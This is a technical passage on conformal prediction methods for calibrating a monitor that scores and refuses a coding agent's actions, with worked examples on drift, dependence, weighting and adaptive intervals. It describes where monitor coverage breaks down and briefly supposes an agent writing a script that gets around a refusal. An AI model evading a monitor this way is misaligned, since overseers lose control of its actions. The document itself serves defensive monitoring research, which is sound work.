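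### The cost of drift and feedback

The bounds on coverage loss for stationary data shrink to zero as the calibration set grows, but the loss from drift does not. Oliveira and colleagues sketch an extension in which the lower bound on coverage falls by a further δ, the total variation distance between the new action's distribution and that of a randomly chosen calibration action.

Suppose the team gives its agent a deployment tool, and 10% of actions now use it. No calibration action used it, so δ is at least 0.1. If the intervals still cover 90% of the other actions but miss every deployment, overall coverage is 81%. Adding another million audited actions from before the change to the calibration set would not recover the lost coverage.

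Feedback can have the same effect. If the team collected its calibration data before it started refusing commands, and 5% of the agent's actions now follow a refusal, the distance could be 0.05 or more. Unlike the change caused by a new tool, this one depends on the threshold, so if the team widens its intervals and refuses more commands as a result, it changes the data again.

*Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (Lee and Matni, 2024) studies the much weaker assumption that no observation depends on the future. Any real agent meets this assumption, with or without feedback, but the error left by the paper's technique may not vanish as the log grows.

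### Average coverage and realised coverage

All the bounds so far concern average coverage. This can differ greatly from realised coverage, which is the share of a particular batch of new actions whose audited severities are inside their intervals. If the intervals cover every action in 90% of runs and none in the other 10%, average coverage is 90%, just as it would be if the misses were spread evenly across runs, but realised coverage in any single run is either 100% or 0%.

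Coverage also varies with the threshold. With independent errors, long-run coverage follows the Beta distribution described earlier and typically differs from the target by an amount of order 1/√n, as *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) also notes. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, measure how far dependence and drift move the actual distribution from this Beta distribution. A change in the new actions shifts the coverage that each threshold achieves, while dependence within the calibration set changes the distribution of the thresholds. If the actual distribution of coverage is close to the Beta distribution, average coverage must be close to its target, but the average can also be on target when the actual distribution has a much larger spread.

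Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive what they believe is the first central limit theorem for realised coverage under temporal dependence. The threshold comes from n calibration observations, and the m test observations follow immediately. If dependence fades fast enough and the errors have a smooth distribution near the threshold, realised coverage is approximately normal for large n and m, with mean 1 − α and standard deviation

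σ√(1/n + 1/m).

The term 1/n comes from the random threshold and 1/m from the random test batch. Each action has an indicator that is 1 if its interval covers the outcome and 0 otherwise, and σ² is the sum of this indicator's covariances with itself at every lag, positive, negative and zero. If errors are independent, only lag zero contributes, so σ² is α(1 − α), or 0.09 for a 90% target. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test actions, the standard deviation is then about 0.013. If misses tend to follow misses, the other covariances are positive and the standard deviation is larger.

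To estimate σ², the team can divide the calibration set into long blocks, compute the coverage in each, and multiply the variance of these values by the block length. Zhai and colleagues tested this on two simulated processes with volatile and calm periods. In the larger samples, with about 524,000 observations each for calibration and testing, the true standard deviations were 1.40 and 1.97 times those for independent data. A test that ignored dependence gave false alarms in 16% and 32% of trials instead of the intended 5%. With the block estimate, the rates were about 5.5%.

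The block estimate did worse with small samples, giving false alarms in 11% and 13% of trials with 512 calibration observations. Replacing the normal cutoff with a wider one from Student's t distribution, to allow for the small number of blocks, reduced these rates to 5% and 6%.

### When dependence fades very slowly

Some processes have long memory, which means that their correlations fade too slowly to have a finite sum. Zhai and colleagues study prediction errors that are weighted sums of all past normally distributed shocks, where the weight on a shock from j steps ago is proportional to j^(−b). These errors have long memory when b is between 1/2 and 1.

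For b above 3/4, the error in realised coverage is still of order 1/√n and approximately normal. At exactly 3/4, it is slightly larger, of order √(log n/n). Below 3/4, it is of order n^(1−2b), and its limiting distribution is not normal. At b = 0.6, the error shrinks like n^(−0.2), so halving it requires 32 times as much data. In simulations with b = 0.6 and about a million observations each for calibration and testing, the middle 95% of realised coverage values still ranged from 84.3% to 94.0%.

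A standard error alone is not enough in this case. The paper instead repeats calibration and testing on many shorter windows within the calibration set, then uses an estimate of b to rescale the resulting errors to the full sample size. With a million observations at b = 0.6, the paper's test had a false alarm rate of 5.7% against a nominal 5%, while two standard methods had rates of about 44%. With about 4,000 observations, the test's rate was 14%, so a team with 1,000 audited actions shouldn't rely on it to settle the question.

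The choice of test can change the conclusion about whether coverage meets its target. On hourly forecasts of electricity demand in New England, realised coverage was about 91.2% against a target of 90%. A test based on exchangeability rejected the 90% target, but the test that allowed for long memory did not.

### Effective sample size

The simplest model of dependence in an agent log assumes that runs are independent but misses within a run are correlated. Suppose the team audits 20 runs of 50 actions each, the miss rate is 10%, and any two miss indicators in the same run have a correlation of 0.2.

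The variance of one indicator is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For the total number of misses in a run, each of the 50 indicators contributes this variance plus its covariances with the 49 others. The variance of the total is therefore

50 × 0.09 × (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 50 × 0.09 × 10.8.

This is 10.8 times the variance for independent misses, so the coverage of the 1,000 actions varies as much as the coverage of about 93 independent ones (1,000/10.8). For a fixed threshold, the standard deviation of realised coverage rises from √(0.09/1,000) ≈ 0.01 to √(0.09/93) ≈ 0.03.

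If the team calibrates on these 20 runs and tests the intervals on 20 more, realised coverage varies with both sets of runs, and its standard deviation is about 0.044. Suppose coverage on the new runs is 85%. If misses were independent, this would be 3.7 standard deviations below the target, and the team would conclude that its intervals had failed. Because misses are correlated, it is only 1.1 standard deviations below, which could easily be chance.

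Longer runs add little because, at a correlation of 0.2, no run, however long, is worth more than 1/0.2 = 5 independent actions, and a run of 50 is already worth 4.6. The team would do better to spread its 1,000 audits across more runs. They would be worth about 556 independent audits with five actions from each of 200 runs, and the full 1,000 with one action from each of 1,000 runs.

The team can estimate the correlation from its own log. The miss rates of 50-action runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.04 if misses were independent and about 0.14 if their correlation were 0.2. An estimate from only 20 runs is rough but precise enough to distinguish these two cases.

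### Which assumptions an agent log could meet

Independence between runs is the most plausible assumption, and it is reasonable if every run starts from a fresh copy of the repository, the agent keeps no memory between runs, and the tasks are unrelated. It fails if one run leaves a broken configuration file that the next one reads. To test it, the team can correlate the miss rates of consecutive runs, then shuffle the order of the runs many times to see how large a correlation arises by chance. With 20 runs, chance often produces correlations of 0.2 or more, so the test would detect only strong correlations.

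Stationarity could hold only while the model version, the tools and the mix of tasks stay the same. Oliveira and colleagues tested financial returns with the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, which looks for wandering like that of a random walk and can miss other changes. The team could instead train a classifier to tell early actions from late ones and test it on runs it hasn't seen. If the classifier is right 60% of the time on equal numbers of each, the total variation distance between the two periods is probably at least about 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Accuracy near 50% is only weak reassurance, since a better classifier might find a difference. Coverage depends only on the scorer's errors, so the team should also compare the distribution of those errors in the two periods.

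Even with a fixed setup, a single run isn't stationary from its first step, because the agent reads files before it edits them. Lee and Matni show that the guarantee can still hold if the process becomes stationary quickly enough, but a run of 50 actions may end before it does.

No test on a finite log can establish β-mixing. Oliveira and colleagues accept quickly vanishing autocorrelation as a reasonable sign of it, and the team can check how fast the correlation between misses falls as the number of steps between them grows. However, even a simple process can have quickly fading correlations without being β-mixing. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, each value is half the sum of the previous value and a coin flip scored 0 or 1, so any later value determines all the earlier ones. Agent transcripts have a similar property, because the context at step 40 contains all of steps 1 to 39.

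Coverage may still hold when the data don't mix. On a variant of the coin-flip process, split conformal prediction with a 90% target had 88.8% coverage with 32 calibration observations and 90.2% with 4,096. The paper's own bound doesn't require mixing and instead depends on how much a change in one random shock affects errors several steps later. The switch coefficient can also stay small when the full transcripts don't mix, if it is computed from the scorer's errors.

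The assumption of no feedback is the least plausible one once the monitor blocks any action. The team can record whether each action came after a refusal in the same run, then compare miss rates between actions that did and those that didn't. A large difference is a warning sign, though refusals may be more common in difficult runs. A stronger test would refuse a random selection of flagged actions in a sandbox where nothing can do real damage. The team could then audit both the flagged actions it let through and what the agent did after each refusal.

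## Calibrating on dependent history with blocks, weights and recent errors

Split conformal prediction does not use the order of the calibration errors. When errors cluster or drift, a method can do better by keeping neighbouring errors together, giving old errors less weight, or predicting the next error from the latest ones.

Suppose the team audits every action in one run as it happens, and the scorer's absolute errors on the first 18 actions are as follows.

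| Actions | Errors |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.04, 0.12, 0.07, 0.10, 0.32, 0.38 |
| 7–12 | 0.28, 0.09, 0.05, 0.14, 0.08, 0.11 |
| 13–18 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.13, 0.35, 0.42, 0.30 |

The agent misread a file twice, and the errors are large at actions 5–7 and 16–18. The team settles for 80% intervals because it has so few cases.

### Permuting blocks

The team may want a margin that holds for several coming actions at once. Neighbouring errors resemble each other, so three errors picked at random from the log don't represent the next three well. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018), in *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning*, compare the new stretch with earlier stretches of the same length. After action 15, the team would find a margin for actions 16 to 18 as follows.

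1. Cut the 18 actions into six blocks of three. The last block holds the three unknown errors.
2. Propose severities for the three new actions, which fills in the last block.
3. Rotate the sequence one block at a time. The block order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 becomes 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, then 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, and so on. Each block comes last once, and the order inside the blocks never changes.
4. For every rotation, compute a score from the last block, such as its largest error. The p-value is the share of the six rotations that score at least as high as the original order.
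5. Keep the proposed severities if the p-value is above α.

The largest errors in the five known blocks are 0.12, 0.38, 0.28, 0.14 and 0.13. If the new block contains an error above 0.38, only the original order has a score that high, so the p-value is 1/6 and the team rejects the proposal. Otherwise the p-value is at least 2/6 and the team keeps it. The margin is therefore 0.38, and the 80% target applies to all three actions jointly. Scoring a block by the sum of its errors would instead allow one large error if the other two were small.

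When the scorer is fixed and the team predicts one new action, blocks of length one give exactly the same result as split conformal prediction, because each rotation puts a different error last. Blocks therefore matter mainly when the team predicts several actions together.

If the data are exchangeable, coverage is at least 1 − α. For dependent data, Chernozhukov and colleagues replace exchangeability with two conditions. The scores from the rotations must approximate the true distribution of the score, and any fitted model must be close to the ideal one. A scorer fixed in advance meets the second condition. The first holds if the data are stationary and strongly mixing, with mixing coefficients that have a finite sum. Strong mixing is a weaker requirement than β-mixing.

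Coverage then approaches its target, but the proven error bound is of order K^(−1/3), up to logarithms, where K is the number of blocks. For 1,000 blocks, this is about 0.1 before constants. Barber and Pananjady's switch-coefficient bound is far tighter for single actions.

In simulations with 100 and 200 observations, each regression error was ρ times the previous one plus noise. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target over a wide range of ρ and fell short only when ρ was very high. These simulations used blocks of length one, so they provide little evidence about longer blocks.

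The method fails under drift because a block from before a model update counts as much as one from yesterday. Long blocks also require a lot of data. A 90% target requires nine past blocks, which is 450 audited actions if each block has 50.

### Discounting old cases

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, handle drift by giving each calibration action a weight.

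1. Before looking at the errors, choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration action. A common choice is wᵢ = ρ^(n+1−i), which shrinks by a factor ρ with every step into the past.
2. Give the new action weight 1 and treat its unknown error as infinite. Divide all the weights by their total, 1 + w₁ + … + wₙ, to get normalized weights w̃ᵢ.
3. Let q be the smallest error such that the errors no larger than q carry at least 1 − α of the normalized weight.

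Equal weights of 1 give split conformal prediction. For q to be finite, the calibration weights must add up to at least 1/α − 1, the same minimum that applied earlier to the number of cases. Geometric weights always add up to less than ρ/(1 − ρ), so ρ must exceed 1 − α. With ρ = 0.9, every 90% interval covers the full range, however long the log is.

The guarantee requires no assumption about the joint distribution:

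coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w̃₁d₁ + … + w̃ₙdₙ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the error sequence before and after swapping error i with the new error. The proof for a fixed scorer resembles the ranking argument for exchangeable data.

1. Pick a position at random according to the normalized weights, and swap the new error with the error there. Position n+1 means no swap.
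2. If the interval misses, the new error lies above the weighted 1 − α quantile of all n+1 errors, wherever the swap has put it. This step requires that no calibration action weigh more than the new one.
3. In any sequence, the positions whose errors lie above that quantile have total weight at most α.
4. Without dependence or drift, a swap would not change the distribution, so the miss rate would be at most α. Otherwise a swap with position i changes the probability by at most dᵢ.

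For exchangeable data every dᵢ is zero, so fixed weights do not reduce coverage, although they make the threshold less stable. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* builds on the same bound to control losses other than misses.

 

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) points out that equal weights recover standard split conformal prediction, so the bound also limits how much coverage that method can lose. Suppose the actions are independent but their distribution drifts slowly, so that the distance between an old action's distribution and the new one's grows by at most 0.0001 per step. With 1,000 calibration actions, the bound on lost coverage is 10 percentage points for equal weights and 2 points for ρ = 0.99.

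After an abrupt change, geometric weights limit the loss to ρᵏ, where k is the number of audited actions since the change. If the vendor updates the model and the team uses ρ = 0.99, the bound is still 37 points after 100 audited actions and falls to 5 points after 300. With ρ = 0.95, it falls below 5 points after 59 actions, but the calibration weights add up to at most 19, the minimum for a 95% interval.

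Barber and colleagues tested the weights on 3,444 observations of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a 90% target and ρ = 0.99. Standard conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes with an average width of 0.565. Weighting raised coverage to 89.0% and the width to 0.606. When the prediction model also gave recent data more weight, coverage was 89.3% and the width fell to 0.527. On a randomly shuffled copy of the data, all three methods covered 90% to 91%.

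The bound can be very loose when neighbouring errors depend strongly on each other. For example, the earlier scorer stays in its current state with probability 0.9. If its errors are always large in one state and small in the other, an error matches both of its neighbours 81% of the time. If we swap that error with the new one from many steps later, the replacement is nearly unrelated to those neighbours and matches both only about 41% of the time. The distance dᵢ is therefore at least about 0.4 for all but the most recent actions.

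With equal weights, the bound for a 90% interval thus guarantees at most about 50% coverage. Setting ρ to 0.99 hardly helps, because in a long log 90% of the calibration weight is still on actions more than ten steps back. For the same process and 1,000 audited actions, the switch-coefficient bound, which moves whole blocks, guarantees about 87%. The weighted method may still cover well here, but its bound is too loose to prove that.

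The loss is also additive, which matters for rare failures. If the target miss rate is 1% and the bound on the loss is 2 percentage points, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%.

### Shifts caused by the agent

Sometimes the team knows how the agent's behaviour has changed. Suppose 10% of the calibration actions were scripts, but after several refusals the agent writes scripts 30% of the time. Giving each script a weight of 3 and every other action a weight of 7/9 makes the calibration data match the current mix. This corrects for covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not.

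An agent that reacts to earlier outcomes needs a more general version, because each choice depends on the whole history. Suppose we know the values of all n+1 errors but not their order. The correct weight for a value is the probability that it came last. *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (2024) gives the formula:

weight of vᵢ = (total density of all orderings that end in vᵢ) / (total density of all orderings).

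For exchangeable errors, every weight is 1/(n+1). *Weighted Conformal Clustering* (2026) states a corresponding coverage guarantee for any joint distribution. However, the formula requires the joint density, which nobody knows for a coding agent, and even 19 errors have about 10¹⁷ orderings. Prinster and colleagues (2024) derive practical versions for AI systems that choose their own data, as in active learning, where a model picks which cases people label next.

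A language model assigns a probability to each action it writes, so the team could in principle compute such weights if the vendor exposes those probabilities. The weights would still fail in the earlier example of a script that gets around a refusal. Actions that look like ordinary file edits are now more likely to be harmful than they were in the calibration set, and reweighting the inputs can't correct a change in the probability of harm given the input. Reweighting also can't help with a new tool that is absent from the calibration set.

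Incorrect weights of this kind can also lower coverage on data that were exchangeable all along. Weights fixed in advance don't carry that risk.

### A sliding window of errors

EnbPI, which Xu and Xie (2020), in *Conformal prediction for time series*, introduced, replaces old errors with new ones as outcomes arrive.

1. Draw a number of random samples with replacement from the T training cases, usually 20 to 50, and fit a model to each sample.
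2. For each training case, combine the predictions of the models that did not see it, and record the signed error. This produces T errors without a separate calibration set.
3. For a new case, combine the models' predictions and add two quantiles of the T errors. The quantiles are 1 − α apart, placed so that the interval is as narrow as possible.
4. When the outcome arrives, add its error to the window and drop the oldest. The models stay as they are.

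A team with a fixed scorer needs only the last two steps.

The theory assumes that each outcome is an unknown function of the features plus noise. Within the window, the noise must be independent with one continuous distribution, although extensions allow stationary, strongly mixing noise. The model must also estimate the function well. Coverage given the current features then differs from 1 − α by at most

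12√(ln(16T)/T) + 4(L + 1)(δ^(2/3) + δ),

where δ bounds the model's estimation error and L limits how steeply the noise distribution can rise. Even with a perfect model, this bound exceeds 100% for windows shorter than about 1,450 errors and falls to 5 points only at about a million. The guarantee is useful only in the limit. It also applies to split conformal prediction under the same assumptions, so the case for the sliding window rests on experiments.

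In one experiment, hourly solar radiation in Atlanta was predicted from past values, with a coverage target of 90%. After training on 10% of the data, EnbPI's intervals covered 89.3% of outcomes and had an average width of 205. A closely related method that never updates its errors covered 74.7%, with an average width of 116. With 28% of the data used for training, EnbPI covered 90.5% and the other method covered 81.9%.

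In a harder test, Xu and Xie trained EnbPI on January to March, removed a quarter of the data and predicted five hours ahead. Average coverage at each hour of the day was between 85% and 90%, but coverage was much lower around August. They suggest that the relation between the features and the radiation had changed, which violates the method's assumptions.

### Predicting the next error

A sliding window still treats all the errors inside it alike. *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (Xu and Xie, 2023) introduces SPCI, which also uses the order of those errors.

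1. Compute the signed errors of the prediction model on past cases.
2. Pair each error with the w errors just before it.
3. Fit a quantile random forest to these pairs. This is a collection of decision trees that estimates the distribution of the next error given the last w.
4. Enter the latest w errors, read off two quantiles 1 − α apart that give the narrowest interval, and add them to the new prediction.
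5. When the outcome arrives, add its error, drop the oldest and refit the forest.

The forest determines the weights. Each tree groups past situations, and a past error gets weight when the errors before it fall into the same group as the latest errors. Averaging over the trees gives a weighted quantile, with weights based on similarity instead of age. SPCI doesn't reserve weight for an infinite new error, as the weighted conformal method does, so it lacks that method's protection when there are few similar cases.

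SPCI's guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that coverage given the current features converges to 1 − α as the number of past errors grows. The proof assumes that those features matter only through the last w errors, that dependence fades as the time gap grows and is the same at every point in time, and that no past error dominates the forest's weights. It also assumes that the distribution of the next error is continuous and changes smoothly with the previous errors. An audit scale with four severities violates the continuity condition. The paper also proves a finite-sample guarantee for exchangeable data, but only for a version of SPCI that reduces to split conformal prediction.

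Xu and Xie compared SPCI with EnbPI and fixed geometric weights on three real series, again with a 90% target. Each cell gives coverage and average width.

| Series | SPCI | EnbPI | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 95%, 2.65 | 93%, 6.38 | 96%, 6.68 |
| Electricity transfers | 93%, 0.22 | 91%, 0.32 | 90%, 0.45 |
| Solar radiation | 91%, 47.6 | 88%, 49.0 | 90%, 102.8 |

SPCI and EnbPI used the same kind of prediction model, so their intervals differ in width because of how they use the errors. The fixed-weight method used a linear model, which may partly explain its wider intervals. The wind series lasted one week, with about 134 test points, so differences of two or three percentage points in its coverage could be chance. The solar widths are not comparable with those in the 2020 paper, which used hourly data and much smaller training sets.

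SPCI did less well when the distribution shifted but the errors were nearly independent, because past errors are little help in predicting the next one. In simulations with abrupt changes, it covered 87% with a width of 3.85, compared with 91% and 4.13 for fixed weights combined with a model that favoured recent data. Lowering α until SPCI covered 90% widened its intervals to 4.18. On three stock price series, its coverage was 89%, 95% and 81%, although Xu and Xie write that SPCI always kept valid coverage there.

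The biggest obstacle for the coding agent is that SPCI needs the errors on the actions just before the new one, and audits are too slow and sparse to supply them. The 2023 paper includes a version that predicts several steps ahead, with intervals that widen as the gap grows. But if the latest known errors come from earlier, unrelated runs, they carry almost no information about the current run.

### The methods on one sequence

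In the 18-action example, where audits are immediate, the team can compute margins for action 16, just before the second cluster, and for action 19, just after three large errors. All the methods use absolute errors to keep the arithmetic short. The weighted method has ρ = 0.9, and the EnbPI window holds nine errors. A single split replaces SPCI's forest, so the team uses only past errors that came right after an error on the same side of 0.2 as the latest one. The intervals are for an action with a risk score of 0.30 and are trimmed at zero.

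| Method | Margin at 16 | Interval | Margin at 19 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 0.28 | [0.02, 0.58] | 0.35 | [0, 0.65] |
| Blocks of three | 0.38 | [0, 0.68] | 0.42 | [0, 0.72] |
| Weights | 0.32 | [0, 0.62] | 0.42 | [0, 0.72] |
| Window of nine | 0.14 | [0.16, 0.44] | 0.35 | [0, 0.65] |
| Simplified SPCI | 0.13 | [0.17, 0.43] | 0.38 | [0, 0.68] |

The block margins are wider partly because they must cover three actions at once. At action 16, the weighted margin is wider than the split conformal one even though it gives the old cluster less weight. The 15 calibration actions have a total weight of only 7.1, so the infinite error assigned to the new action takes up 12 of the 20 percentage points of allowed miscoverage.

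Action 16 had an error of 0.35, which exceeds all four single-action margins. The block margin covers that error but not the 0.42 error at action 17, so the joint prediction fails too. The window and the simplified SPCI have the narrowest margins at this point because the preceding errors were small.

Once the cluster has begun, SPCI adapts fastest. If action 19 had an error of 0.05, the simplified SPCI margin for action 20 would drop from 0.38 to 0.14, while the window margin would stay at 0.35 and the weighted margin would fall only to 0.38. SPCI's larger drop would be right if one small error reliably marks the end of a cluster, but the 18 audited actions contain only one completed cluster to learn this from.

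## Correcting the interval after each observed miss

The methods so far compute a margin from past errors without checking whether their earlier intervals contained the outcomes. A team that audits its agent's actions can see every miss and widen the next interval. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method based on this idea whose long-run miss rate approaches the target on any sequence of data, even one with drift and feedback. The guarantee applies to the long-run average and gives little assurance about any particular interval.

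### The update and its proof

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working level αₜ that changes after every action.

1. Start with a level α₁, usually the target α itself.
2. For action t, compute the conformal interval as if αₜ were the acceptable miss rate.
3. When the audit result arrives, set missₜ to 1 if the severity is outside the interval and to 0 if it is inside.
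4. Set αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ), where γ > 0 is the step size.

With a 10% target miss rate, each miss lowers the level by 0.9γ, which widens the next interval. Each covered outcome raises the level by 0.1γ, so nine of them offset one miss. The interval is the full range if the level falls below 0 and empty if it rises above 1.

The proof first shows that the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When the level is below 0, the interval covers the full range and cannot miss, so the next step raises the level. Since each step is smaller than γ, the level never falls below −γ. The same argument gives the upper bound, because when the level is above 1 the interval is empty and always misses, so the next step lowers the level.

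Adding up the first T updates cancels all the intermediate levels and leaves

α_(T+1) = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).

Dividing by γT shows that the miss rate differs from α by (α₁ − α_(T+1))/(γT). Because the level stays in its range, this difference is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

The argument uses no probabilities, so it holds whatever the agent does. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the bound is 19/T, so after 1,000 audited actions the miss rate is within 1.9 percentage points of 10%. With γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, and the same precision takes about 10,000 actions.

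This guarantee, unlike the one for split conformal prediction, applies to the realised miss rate on the team's own sequence. Misses can still concentrate on shell commands. The team can keep a separate level for each kind of action, but T is then the number of actions of that kind alone. For 200 database migrations and γ = 0.05, the bound is 9.5 percentage points.

### Three misses in a row

Suppose the team uses α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and a fixed calibration set of n = 99 errors, and the first three intervals all miss.

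| Action | Level | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th smallest error | miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 95th smallest error | miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | largest error | miss |
| 4–12 | −0.035 to 0.005 | full range | covered |
| 13 | 0.010 | largest error | |

The interval remains the full range for two actions after the level returns to zero. This is because a finite margin with 99 errors requires a level of at least 1/(n+1) = 0.01, and each covered outcome raises the level by 0.005.

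If actions 13 to 30 are also covered, the level returns to 0.10. The team has then seen three misses in 30 actions, exactly 10%. But nine of the 27 covered outcomes had intervals that included every possible severity, so a reviewer learned nothing from those intervals.

A smaller step avoids this, but the interval then barely widens after misses. With γ = 0.005, three misses lower the level only to 0.0865, and the margin moves from the 90th to the 92nd smallest error.

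### How large should the step be?

The best step depends on how fast the data change. To study this, Gibbs and Candès assume that a hidden environment moves randomly between states and that outcomes are independent once the states are known. Let D be the average change per action in the level that would give a miss probability of exactly α. Let L be the fastest rate at which the miss probability changes with the level. After the method has settled down, the average squared gap between the actual miss probability and α is at most

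L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2.

A larger step works better when drift is fast, but it also adds noise, which increases the second term of the bound. The bound is smallest at γ = √(2D), but it is loose even there. With L = 2 and D = 0.0000125, the best step is 0.005, and the bound still allows a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

The experiments are more encouraging. Using γ = 0.005, the 2021 paper predicted the daily volatility of stocks and measured coverage over two-year windows. ACI's coverage varied about as much as it would if each interval had an independent 10% chance of missing. With a fixed level, coverage sometimes moved far from 90%, for example on Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis. The paper plots four stocks, chosen from 12 because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but reports that ACI did well on all 12. ACI's coverage varied much more when the nonconformity score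 did not divide each error by the predicted volatility.

Since the team doesn't know D, it could try several step sizes at once. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) run a copy of ACI for each candidate step size and choose among the copies at random, giving more weight to those that have done well. After each audit, they find the highest level whose interval would have contained the outcome and compare each copy's level with it. For a 10% target, a copy's loss is 0.9 times the difference if its level was too high and 0.1 times the difference if it was too low. Larger losses reduce a copy's weight more. Every copy also receives a small share of the total weight, so one with a large step size can take over quickly after an abrupt change. An earlier scheme by Zaffran and colleagues gives old and recent losses similar importance,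 which can delay this switch.

### Tracking the margin directly

The jump to the full range in the example happens because ACI adjusts a level and then looks up the matching calibration error. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) adjusts the margin q itself. In its simplest form, the update is

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(missₜ − α).

If the margin starts at 0.20 and η = 0.05, three misses raise it to 0.335. An action with a risk score of 0.30 then gets the interval [0, 0.635] instead of [0, 1]. For errors between 0 and 1, nearly the same proof as before bounds the gap between the long-run miss rate and the target by (1 + η)/(ηT), which is 21/T here.

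The step is now in units of severity, so a good step size depends on how large the errors are. In practice, the method multiplies η by the range of recent errors, according to *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025).

The full method adds two more terms from control engineering. The first responds to the accumulated excess of misses over the whole sequence, so a small but persistent excess eventually produces a large correction. *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2025) gives the usual choice, a tangent function that becomes infinite once the excess passes a limit, which makes the interval full or empty. The second is a separate model's forecast of the next error's quantile, which replaces qₜ in the update. If the agent deploys only on Fridays and the scorer does worse on deployments, the forecast can widen the intervals on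 Friday morning, before the first miss.

### Smaller steps and recomputed errors

With a fixed step, the margin keeps moving even when the data are independent and come from one distribution. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) shows that a fixed step produces empty or full sets infinitely often. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the margin converges to the correct value on such data, and the long-run guarantee still holds on any other sequence.

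Shrinking steps make the method slow to respond to late changes. Suppose the step after t actions is t^(−0.7). After 10,000 actions, the step is about 0.0016, so a miss raises the margin by 0.0014. If a model update then doubles the scorer's errors, it takes at least 140 misses to raise the margin from 0.20 to 0.40.

The calibration errors may also be out of date, because errors computed before the team refits its scorer come from the old scorer. In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) recompute every error in the window each time an outcome arrives. For each past case, they use the prediction the current model would make if it were fitted without that case. Refitting the model once per case would be far too slow, but for some models the new error equals the ordinary error divided by 1 − S, where S measures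 how strongly the case influences its own prediction. They then apply the usual ACI update. Their intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods.

The shortcut works for linear smoothers, models whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes, but a language-model guard isn't a linear smoother. The team could still fit a linear smoother that predicts audited severity from the guard's score and a few features of the action, and recompute that model's errors.

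### The useless-sets objection

A method can meet its long-run target without learning anything. If the team reports the full range for nine actions and an empty set for the tenth, and repeats this forever, the miss rate is exactly 10% on any sequence, even without a scorer or audits.

ACI with a very large step comes close to this. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 10 and the level starts at 0.1. If the first interval misses, the level drops to −8.9 and the next nine intervals are the full range. If the first interval covers, the level rises to 1.1, the next set is empty and misses, and eight full ranges follow. Either way, the level is back at 0.1 after ten actions, with exactly one miss. At least nine of every ten sets are useless, yet the bound on the long-run error is only 1.09/T, compared with 19/T for γ = 0.05.

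In their 2023 paper, Gibbs and Candès discuss a milder form of this objection, which they credit to Bastani and colleagues. In this version, ACI might never find the right level and might reach its target coverage only because intervals that are too wide offset others that are too narrow. Gibbs and Candès reply with experiments in which their method, which uses several step sizes, does not oscillate between the two. They also prove that the method controls coverage error over shorter periods. This is a stronger defence than long-run coverage, but the guarantee depends on how fast the right level changes, whereas long-run coverage holds for arbitrary data.

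The team can check its own intervals for the problem using two measures that El Halabi and Brandt (2026) report alongside coverage in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*. One is the worst gap between the miss rate and the target in any window of 100 or 250 steps. The other is the interval score, which equals the interval's width plus, after a miss, 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end. Lower scores are better. With α = 0.1, the full range from 0 to 1 always scores 1. An interval of [0.10, 0.50] scores 0.4 if it contains the severity, but 3.7 if the severity is 2/3. If the team's average score is above 1, reporting the full range every time would score better.

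### The price of a strict long-run guarantee

A strict enough guarantee makes some useless sets unavoidable. Perfect intervals that each miss independently with probability 10% would miss an average of 1,000 times over 10,000 actions, with a standard deviation of 30. The margin update with η = 0.05 always keeps the number of misses within 21 of its target. After 10,000 actions, perfect intervals would violate that limit about half the time, so any method that enforces it must sometimes change intervals that were already right.

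*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* gives a lower bound for any method that must keep its miss rate within κT^(−β) of the target α for every T and every possible sequence, where a larger β is a stricter requirement. The bound compares the method's sets with ideal sets that miss with probability exactly α, on independent data from one distribution. For the hardest distributions, the number of actions whose outcome is in exactly one of the two sets must grow at least as fast as T^max(1/2, β).

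The √T part comes from learning the distribution from data, and split conformal prediction has it too. Enforcing the guarantee therefore doesn't increase the growth rate up to β = 1/2, where the permitted deviation matches the natural fluctuation of the misses. For larger β, the part due to enforcement determines the growth rate.

A simple method achieves the best possible rate. It uses split conformal prediction by default. If a miss on the next action would cross the upper limit, it returns the full range instead, and if a covered outcome would cross the lower limit, it returns an empty set. ACI with steps proportional to t^(−(1−β)) satisfies the same kind of guarantee but accumulates more disagreement.

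| β | Split conformal with forced sets | ACI with shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | T^0.5 | T^0.65 |
| 0.5 | T^0.5 | T^0.75 |
| 0.7 | T^0.7 | T^0.85 |

Simulations with 250,000 steps agreed with these rates. At β = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the method almost never forced a set.

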